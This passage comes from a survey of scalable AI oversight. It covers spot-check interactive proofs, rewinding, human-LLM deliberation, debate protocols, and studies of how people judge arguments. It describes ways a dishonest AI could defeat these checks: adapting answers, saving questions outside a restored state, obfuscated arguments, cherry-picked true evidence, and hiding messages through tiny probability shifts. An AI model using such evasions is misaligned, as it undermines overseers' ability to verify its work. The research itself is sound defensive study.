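Even when an argument is robust, the AI could wait to see which judgments the overseer asks about and then adjust its answers. It could also get every judgment right but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Chen, Kalai and Xi solve both problems with an *interactive proof*, an exchange in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a statement is true. Here the prover is the AI, and the verifier is a program that can ask a person a few questions.

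They treat the task as a long computation that sometimes pauses for a human judgment. Checking a legal contract, for example, could involve asking a person whether each passage is correct. Earlier answers may determine which question comes next. Computer scientists call the source of such answers an *oracle*, because the computation uses the answers without access to how the source arrived at them.

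One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and lists every question with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code, calculated from the whole list, that works like a fingerprint. The AI can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint, so it can no longer change its answers.
3. It proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed conclusion. The verifier can check this proof without repeating the computation or seeing the full list.
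4. The verifier draws 2/*ε* positions on the list at random. The AI reveals the questions and answers there and shows that they match the fingerprint.
5. A person answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects the conclusion if any answer differs.

If the conclusion is wrong but the proof in step 3 is valid, some of the answers must be false, and robustness means that more than a fraction *ε* of them are. The random draw misses all of these with probability at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>2/*ε*</sup>, which is never more than about 13.5%. For *ε* = 5%, the person answers 40 questions. Running the protocol again with a new draw lowers the risk further.

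The protocol works even if the AI is dishonest, whereas debate, which the next section covers, requires one of two opposing AIs to argue for the truth. But the protocol can fail when a single false answer may decide the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, essentially for this reason, no protocol of this kind works for every computation with an oracle.

A single random question is enough, however, if the answers all lie on a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one false answer forces the AI to be wrong almost everywhere. A database can be encoded this way, but there is no reason to expect human judgments to follow such a pattern.

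The protocol can also reject correct conclusions. The theory assumes that an honest AI has access to the same answers as the verifier, but in practice the AI would often have to predict what a person would say, since asking people about every claim would defeat the purpose of spot checks. An AI that predicted 1% of the answers wrongly would fail at least one of 40 checks about a third of the time, even though its conclusion would hold despite those mistakes. The protocol could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to give the same protection.

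### Hiding the sample

In Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol, the verifier must wait for the AI to commit to its answers before choosing questions. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes this exchange for robust computations that need limited memory. The AI sends one short proof, which it can update as its work continues. A secret key that the AI never sees determines which answers the verifier will check.

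They also prove that some concealment or randomness is necessary. Suppose the AI sends a single proof, the setup is public and short, and the verifier follows a fixed procedure that looks at only a small share of the answers. In some cases, a dishonest AI then has a real chance of getting a false conclusion accepted. This holds even for a simple majority vote that is robust, because a predictable verifier can miss all of the many false answers that robustness guarantees.

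People without the secret key can't check the proof themselves. Goldwasser and Kalai avoid this problem by having the source of each answer sign it digitally. An AI would have to forge a signature to change an answer, so anyone can check the proof, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. This suits databases and online services, but it would save little human time where people supply the answers, because a person would have to answer every query the computation makes and sign each answer.

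### Returning the AI to a saved state

A verifier who controls the computer an AI runs on can save the AI's state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this in place of the fingerprint. Once the AI has prepared its full list of answers, the verifier saves the AI's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. After each restoration the AI has no memory of the previous question, so it can't adapt its answers to earlier ones, just as if it had written down the whole list in advance.

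The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. The AI encodes its answers, together with a record of the computation, in a form that spreads each piece of information over many positions. The verifier reads a few positions to test whether the record leads to the claimed conclusion.
2. The verifier picks about 1.8/*ε* of the human judgments at random and recovers each question and the AI's answer from the encoded record.
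3. It compares those answers with the true ones and accepts only if every test passes.

One run accepts a false conclusion with probability at most one third, and repeated runs reduce the risk as far as the overseer wants. After a one-time preparation for each kind of computation, the verifier's work barely grows with the length of the computation. The guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power, whereas the fingerprint version depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for the AI to solve.

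Guan and colleagues tried the method on recognising handwritten digits, with a small image classifier in place of the human. The classifier saw only six bright pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation showed the classifier many random views of one image and reported whether most of its answers agreed on a particular digit. A majority of many weak judgments can be very stable. Here, about 30% of the answers typically had to change before the result did.

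The researchers increased the number of views from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier checked a median of 74 to 80 judgments, usually about 76, which was enough to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier needed 840,000 times fewer judgments than the full computation and finished in 12% of the time. However, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation.

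The experiment shows that checking still takes little work as the computation grows, but it was an easy case. The researchers used 50 images selected for being robust. They also point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by looking at about as many random views itself. The protocol is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, and the digit task involved neither.

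The guarantee assumes that the computation is robust, that the judgments the verifier uses as a standard are correct, and that the AI has no memory outside the saved state. An AI agent that could write to a file elsewhere, or message another copy of itself, could record the questions and look them up after the overseer restored its state. The overseer would therefore have to cut off the AI's network access and shared storage during the check, or restore those as well.

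### When the person can make mistakes

These protocols treat the human answer as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes. The person questions an AI about one fixed claim, checks what it supplies, and decides when the checks have provided enough evidence. Three numbers describe each check:

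- *q* is the highest probability that the check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest AI supplies what the check needs.

Allowing for human error, a false claim passes a check with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest probability of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. They reject it if any check fails or if they run out of time before reaching that score.

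Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person accepts a 5% risk, so the score has to reach 20. A person who never made mistakes would double the score with each pass and need five passes. A person who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time has a *q̄* of 0.55 and needs six passes.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that the probability of a false claim ever reaching the threshold is at most *δ*, however the AI responds. A false claim passes the next check with probability at most *q̄*, and passing multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, so the score can't rise on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The person can therefore look at the score after every check and stop at any time without increasing the risk.

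The second theorem concerns true claims defended by an honest AI. If *K* checks are enough to reach the threshold and fit within the available time, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least

*a*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>K</sub>*c*<sub>K</sub>.

Each added check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the example with six checks, even if the AI always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance of passing (0.9<sup>6</sup>). So the limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no number of these checks can guarantee both limits.

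### Checking a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, so the AI can't leave out an awkward one. In each round, the organiser picks one of the *J* requirements at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a random check done correctly has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing it.

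A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements: one availability check for each session, and two checks for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a schedule that breaks one requirement, 332 random checks must all pass. The organiser has practically no chance of doing all 332 correctly, so even a perfect schedule has no useful guarantee of being accepted. Checking each requirement once would take less than a third as many checks.

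A single conflict in the schedule makes the claim false. Random draws in this protocol can also repeat a requirement. Even an organiser who never made mistakes and never drew the same requirement twice would need 95 checks for a 95% guarantee, by the *k*/*n* rule. Sampling therefore makes little sense for a short list on which every item is essential.

The organiser may also want to follow up on something suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed probability of a random check and the AI can't tell which kind of question it is answering. Questions prompted by suspicion might expose a conflict sooner, but they don't count in the formula, because a clever AI could have steered the organiser towards harmless entries. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

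### Several small checks or one large one

A large check can cover a whole argument, but a person may be more likely to get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that has multiplied two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and claims that the product is *C*. The person can redo the whole multiplication, which exposes any error if they do it correctly. They can also use a quicker test, in which they choose a random column *t* of zeros and ones and check whether

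*A*(*Bt*) = *Ct*.

If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, and the test takes far fewer calculations than multiplying the full tables.

The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. Both methods get the same total effort. The calculation assumes that people check less reliably when they must keep more material in mind.

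| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication, with an easier layout | 3.4% | 96.6% |

Five small tests meet both targets, while one full multiplication lets through too many wrong products. Four small tests would also let through too many, and six would reject too many correct products. Each small test has to be about 99% reliable, whereas the full multiplication would need to be only 95% reliable, because a correct product has to pass all five tests.

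Small checks are therefore better only if splitting the work makes each one so much easier that it makes up for dividing the person's effort and for the extra chances to fail. If a better layout halves the mental load of the full multiplication, as in the last row, the single large check also meets both targets. An overseer might get more from a clearer display or a calculator than from more rounds of questions.

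All of these reliability figures are assumptions. A person's average success rate wouldn't be enough for the theorems, either. The minimum *c* has to hold for every check, even if the AI words an accurate answer so that it is hard to check. (A later section covers how reliably people judge single steps.)

The simulations that accompany the theory used only language models. One model defended an answer, and another questioned it and decided whether to accept it. On 198 difficult science questions, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were clearly more accurate than the rest for two of three pairs of models. When the researchers told the defender to argue for a wrong answer, the questioner accepted it in 12 of 198 cases, or in 18 when they also told the defender to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model.

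On 513 harder questions, the questioning model in one pair accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. It chose its own questions and used no evidence threshold, so these results don't test the theorems. But they suggest that questioning an AI without checks of known strength can fail when the original questions are too hard for the questioner.

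## Debate: letting an opposing AI choose the disputed step

A few random checks will probably miss a single false claim in a long argument. A second AI that knew which claim was false could point to it, and a person would then need to check only that claim. In *debate*, one AI argues for a conclusion and an opposing AI attacks the claim it considers weakest. The two keep narrowing the dispute until a person can settle it.

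Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave more true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors say only experiments can show whether this is true of real people and AI systems.

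### From a code change to a version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debate about a large code change:

1. The first AI submits the change and claims that it works.
2. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first AI goes through the function step by step for that input and argues that the value is right.
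4. The opponent disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library. It claims that the library function behaves differently.
5. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
6. The opponent replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change. If the opponent is right, the judge has found a real fault. If the opponent is wrong, that is evidence that the whole change is sound, but only because a good opponent would have raised a better objection if it had one. A weak opponent's failure to find a fault is very little evidence.

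In the filter memo, an opponent that had read the laboratory report could object that the laboratory ran its test at half the plant's flow. The overseer would then look up one figure instead of spending an hour on the report.

### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

If each claim in an argument depends on ten others, and this continues for five levels, the argument has 100,000 claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path down and examines only one claim per level. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but an amateur can watch two professionals play one game and get some idea of which is better.

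For debate to work, each AI has to stick to its line of argument. An AI that switches to another loses, because otherwise it could keep changing the subject.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, an AI claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for separate counts for 0–49 and 50–99. The true counts are 15 and 10, so the AI must get at least one wrong to reach 26. If it says 15 and 11, the opponent disputes the upper half and asks for counts for 50–74 and 75–99. Each round halves the disputed range, and after seven rounds the AI has to defend a claim about one number, such as that 99 is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check that last number. For numbers up to a billion, the same method would take about 30 rounds.

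Irving and colleagues also prove a general result, using a computer program in place of the human judge. The program runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What it can decide depends on how much help it gets:

- With no help, it can decide the problems in the class P, which are those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
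- If one AI supplies a solution for it to check, it can decide the problems in NP.
- If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns, it can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of *memory*, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

PSPACE almost certainly contains much harder problems than NP. The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE question *q* can be written as a game of the form

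∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …),

which means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is an answer, and so on, after which the judge *H* says yes. The first AI can force a win exactly when the true answer is yes.

The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge always applies its rule correctly. Perfect play turned out to be the most troublesome assumption. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

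### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what happened when people debated physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges had passed a short reasoning test but knew too little physics to solve the problems themselves. (A later section covers trials of debate with human judges.)

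Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, some debaters used a vague word and decided later what it had meant. The researchers then let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word appeared. But they found no rule that stopped debaters from building an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had studied.

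The debater starts with the false answer and looks for a related claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. They then argue that this claim is true and that the answer follows from it. They defend each of those points the same way, and so on.

Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic how well this hides an error. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a statement that neither side can settle. The debater makes two claims:

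- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because it applies only when *A* is true. The debater can split both claims again, using a new unknown statement for each. Every round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and neither debater can do better than guess which one is false.

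In a more familiar example, a quick test can prove that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't identify its factors, 7 and 13.

Barnes and Christiano apply this to RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. The honest debater can learn from a quick test that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell which half contained a factor, it could keep halving the range until it found the factor, and factoring would be easy. The honest debater would therefore have to guess which claim to dispute, whereas in the prime-counting debate it could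 count the primes in each half and see which count was wrong.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can then copy the honest debater's complaint and say that some step of this proof must be wrong, but that they can't tell which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a mistake. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

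Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could point out that the proof is much easier to check than the number is to factor, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. The judge had no such clue in the physics debates, because the honest arguments were also long and complicated. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half the argument had been filled in. To decide in favour of the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which was probably too much to expect.

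They concluded that people could trust a debate only when a random path would likely expose an error. The argument therefore has to be short, or robust in the sense of the previous section. This was a serious setback because the opponent was supposed to be much better than chance at finding the error.

### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to make the first AI write down every step before the opponent responds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that this works when each step is simple enough for a person to judge. The opponent reads the full argument and names one step, and the person checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. An honest AI can win with only slightly more computation than the task requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

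Under this rule, an AI that claimed RSA-2048 was prime by ruling out factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which no computer could finish. The honest AI could write out the quick test in full. This method requires one of the AIs to be honest, unlike the sampling protocols in the previous section, but it works even when a single error decides the result, as in a contract where a misplaced comma could cost millions.

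Because human answers vary, another version has the AI state how likely a person is to agree with each step. In one example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it thinks there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this estimate, several people assess the study, and the first AI wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

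When the outcome of a step is uncertain, a dishonest AI could pick a convenient outcome every time. Each step would look plausible, but the final result would be very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem unsolved. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have both AIs contribute to a random number that decides each outcome, so neither AI can control the outcome.

The guarantee then depends on a number *K*. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result may change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. In a chain of steps, small changes add up and *K* can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgments.

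A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the AI's stated probability would have to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, and settling one dispute would take about 20 million human answers. That makes the protocol impractical as written, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a more careful analysis might reduce it a lot.

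A bigger limitation is that the first AI has to write out its whole argument. For a code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026). *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version that people could check is far too long for it to produce. The method also can't help with conclusions that have no written argument a person could check, even with plenty of time.

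### Making the opponent state probabilities

The 2026 paper takes a different approach, called *prover-estimator debate*. The first AI, the *prover*, doesn't have to write out the whole argument. Its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the error.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the conclusion is true.
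2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the conclusion into a few smaller claims, with a rule for how they decide it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false among these claims.
4. The prover is paid according to whether the new probabilities fit the estimator's earlier one.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, which becomes the conclusion for the next round.
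6. After the last round, a person judges the one claim that is left.

In step 4, the computer draws one combination at random from the estimator's new probabilities and works out whether the conclusion would be true. The prover receives

*r*<sup>*k*</sup> × *s* × (*m* − *p*),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, and *m* is 1 if the conclusion comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's verdict *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number *k* counts down to zero and *r* is normally less than 1, so later rounds are worth more. In step 6, *m* is the person's judgment. The prover also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with its answer.

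Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a drug works because at least two of three studies support it, and in fact all three do. There is one split before the person judges, and *r* is 1/2. The estimator can tell the truth throughout or start by saying that the conclusion is only 20% likely.

| What the estimator does | Starting payment | Step 4 | Human judgment | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
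| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Says 20%, then gives probabilities that fit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the prover earns 0.40 because the estimator contradicts itself. In the third, the estimator avoids the contradiction by giving each study only a 47% chance of supporting the drug. But the prover then picks a study, the person confirms that it supports the drug, and the prover earns the difference. The estimator therefore does best by telling the truth.

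This is an example of *completeness*, which means an honest prover can secure a minimum payoff whatever the estimator does. The prover must know the right answer to every claim it makes, and its argument must meet a condition called stability, explained below.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't expect to do well, even with an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but not which range contains the factor. The estimator therefore treats the conclusion as certainly false and exactly one of the ten claims as wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. This gives each claim of "no factor in this range" a probability of 90%.

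With these numbers, the prover gains nothing on average in step 4. If it picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. It could do better only if it knew where the factor was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed prover, some estimator can do this in general by giving probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. The estimator's work is limited but grows very quickly with the number of claims in each split. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split the argument into small groups of claims.

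Another limitation is that the proof builds this estimator step by step using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produced something similar.

### Arguments that are too fragile

An argument is *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its claims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. More exactly, a split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

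*ρ* × *ε*.

This has to hold even if the errors are related. The protocol sets *r* to 1/*ρ* and guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of splits. With five splits, this is 1/64 if *ρ* is 2 and one millionth if *ρ* is 10. A payoff that small would be very hard to notice during training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If that quarter were chosen at random, each supportive study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4.

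When a conclusion depends on every claim in a chain of ten, one error makes it fail. If exactly one claim were wrong and each was equally likely to be the one, each would have a 10% chance of error and the conclusion would certainly fail, so *ρ* is 10. The filter memo's split into lead removal, flow and supply has a *ρ* of 3, because all three must be true. Its split of supply into the supplier and the old stock has a *ρ* of 1, because either is enough.

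The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, describes an estimator that could give each claim a probability that depended on whether earlier claims were true. The stability condition was also about these conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. The July 2026 version instead limits the change in each claim's overall (*marginal*) probability and has the estimator give probabilities for all combinations of answers.

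The corrected protocol still fails for some correct arguments. Suppose *ρ* is set to 2, and an honest prover offers a proof that depends on ten true lemmas. A dishonest estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one lemma is wrong, with each equally likely. The honest estimator gave these same probabilities in the factoring case. The prover picks a lemma, the person confirms it, and the prover earns only 0.1, less than the 0.25 it would get from an honest estimator. Each further split of this kind divides the prover's gain by ten.

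A prover can therefore lose even when it knows the right answer to the question and to every smaller claim, because every argument it can produce is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from a false one with a hidden error, and they would rather reject both. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. That is sensible for scientific evidence or a legal case, but mathematical proofs are supposed to depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for the rest.

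In a reply to the 2025 post, Barnes praised the theory but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol did not solve the original examples. She said people could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was recognising the good arguments among them. She was commenting on the first version, but the correction doesn't answer this objection. Irving agreed that researchers need more experiments to learn how often the problem occurs.

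The answer depends largely on whether honest AIs can usually find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that they can when there is enough independent evidence, but asked whether a judge could tell that the evidence was independent. The twelve mouse studies of a cancer drug described earlier looked like independent evidence, but they all depended on one assumption.

### From theory to training

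Both protocols are mainly methods for training AI systems. Under the 2023 proposal, people judge disputes during training and afterwards rely on the first AI's answer unless the opponent points out a flaw. The 2026 guarantees cover average payoffs over many questions, so an overseer can't use them to determine whether a particular memo is right. They also assume that the two AIs know roughly the same things. Irving wrote in the discussion of the 2025 post that a much stronger prover could make arguments its opponent could not defend against.

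In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AIs with prover-estimator debate, using a small language model with about one billion parameters for both roles. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and larger models judged the final claims. The training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative debates.

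Guan and Hou conclude that model size is only part of the problem, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it through ordinary training. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Models this small struggled even with the rules, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result doesn't show how today's best models would do.

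The person judging the debate can also be wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people might refuse to give up existing false beliefs, however good the argument against them. They also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, where the debate ends at one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. A judge with basic mathematical knowledge might still be able to check the inference's logical form, but could also miss a hidden flaw.

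Random mistakes are easier to handle because adding more judges can help. But if most people make the same mistake, the AIs will learn to give the answer people wrongly prefer. Irving is particularly concerned about using debate to judge AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work. Buhl and colleagues (2025) have sketched a debate-based *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count systematic human error among the gaps researchers still have to fill in that safety case.

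### Misleading people with true evidence

An AI can mislead a judge without saying anything false. In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had two AI players debate which digit an image showed. As in the digit experiment in the previous section, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When the players took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to commit to a digit first, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest player still won about one game in nine, even though it could reveal only real pixels. It was especially good at making a 5 look like an 8, or a 4 look like a 9.

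In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw that a debater could make several true claims that together suggested a false answer. They fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims supported. The opponent could then dispute the overall impression instead of having to pick one claim.

That rule protects only the answer to the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It could win with several sets of true evidence. If it is also trying to get people to blame poor maintenance, it can choose the evidence that suggests poor maintenance. The verdict is right and every statement is accurate, so the opponent has nothing to object to.

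They study this mathematically in the 2023 protocol, where the AI states a probability at each step. The AI has a hidden message with two possible values, such as whether or not to blame maintenance. It adds a tiny amount Δ to every probability for one value and subtracts it for the other. If Δ is small enough, this hardly affects its chance of winning. One shifted probability reveals almost nothing, but the shifts all point in the same direction. Over *T* steps, the information in the record grows at least in proportion to

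Δ<sup>2</sup> × *T*

until it approaches the full message.

With the protocol's published constants and *K* = 1, the theorem covers shifts of less than 1/2,400, so a message would need millions of steps to come through clearly. The calculation also measures how much information the record contains, and a judge might not notice that information or be influenced by it. Holland and colleagues have shown that the guarantee of a correct verdict does not rule out this kind of influence, but they have not shown that it would work on people in an ordinary debate.

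They also propose a partial fix that lets the opponent object if the AI's probabilities have been off in the same direction, on average, over a window of recent steps. A longer window can catch a smaller bias, but the judge has to do more checking. An honest AI still wins at least 60% of the time when its answer is correct, while an AI with a large enough constant bias wins less than 1% of the time. To catch the tiny shifts covered by the first theorem, the window has to be longer than 256 steps.

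The fix compares stated probabilities with human judgments, so it wouldn't stop an AI from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention. An overseer could accept that the bridge is unsafe and close it, but should treat the cause of the damage as an open question, because the opponent had no reason to challenge what the evidence implied about that cause.

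## How well people judge arguments and single steps

Sampling and debate can both reduce an overseer's job to judging one claim or one inference. This helps only if the overseer judges it correctly, without accepting a false step or rejecting a true one. Psychologists have measured both mistakes for decades, mostly with short logic problems. Other researchers have studied experts checking proofs and research papers.

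### Other people's arguments and one's own

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and for deciding whether to be persuaded. On this account, people making an argument look for reasons on their own side and settle for weak ones, because a listener can always object, while people hearing an argument have more reason to be careful, since a bad one could mislead them. If they are right, overseers have an advantage in judging arguments, because they always judge ones that somebody else wrote.

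In a 1979 experiment, students received either strong or weak arguments for a new final exam. One strong argument was data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. One weak argument was a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. Students who would have to take the exam were much more influenced by the strong arguments.

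In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, but in one study 80% got it right when they worked in groups. In the transcripts, most people changed their minds only after someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Many people who can't find the solution can therefore recognise a good argument for it.

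Groups help less when everyone already agrees. Mercier and Sperber report that members then give each other more reasons for the shared view and don't examine those reasons critically. A review team that likes an AI's conclusion could become more confident in it without checking anything.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test of the theory. The researchers asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the other participant's argument was their own, and the researchers told them that they had given a different answer.

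When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones.

A second experiment asked 174 people for a quick intuitive answer and then for an argument supporting it. Writing the argument hardly improved their answers. On one problem, people changed 17% of their invalid answers and 13% of their valid ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers later showed people their own arguments on that problem as if someone else had written them. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the invalid arguments and 43% of the valid ones.

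People in these experiments judged other people's arguments better than their own, but still not very well. About a third accepted an invalid argument, and about two fifths rejected a valid one. The researchers had also told each person that their own earlier answer was different from the argument's, so everyone started out disagreeing with it. An overseer who hopes to approve a project starts out inclined to agree with an argument for it.

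Leaving out people who noticed the trick may also have distorted the results. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the problem noticed it, compared with 41% of those who hadn't, so the analysis excluded many of the better reasoners. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention.

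### Believable conclusions

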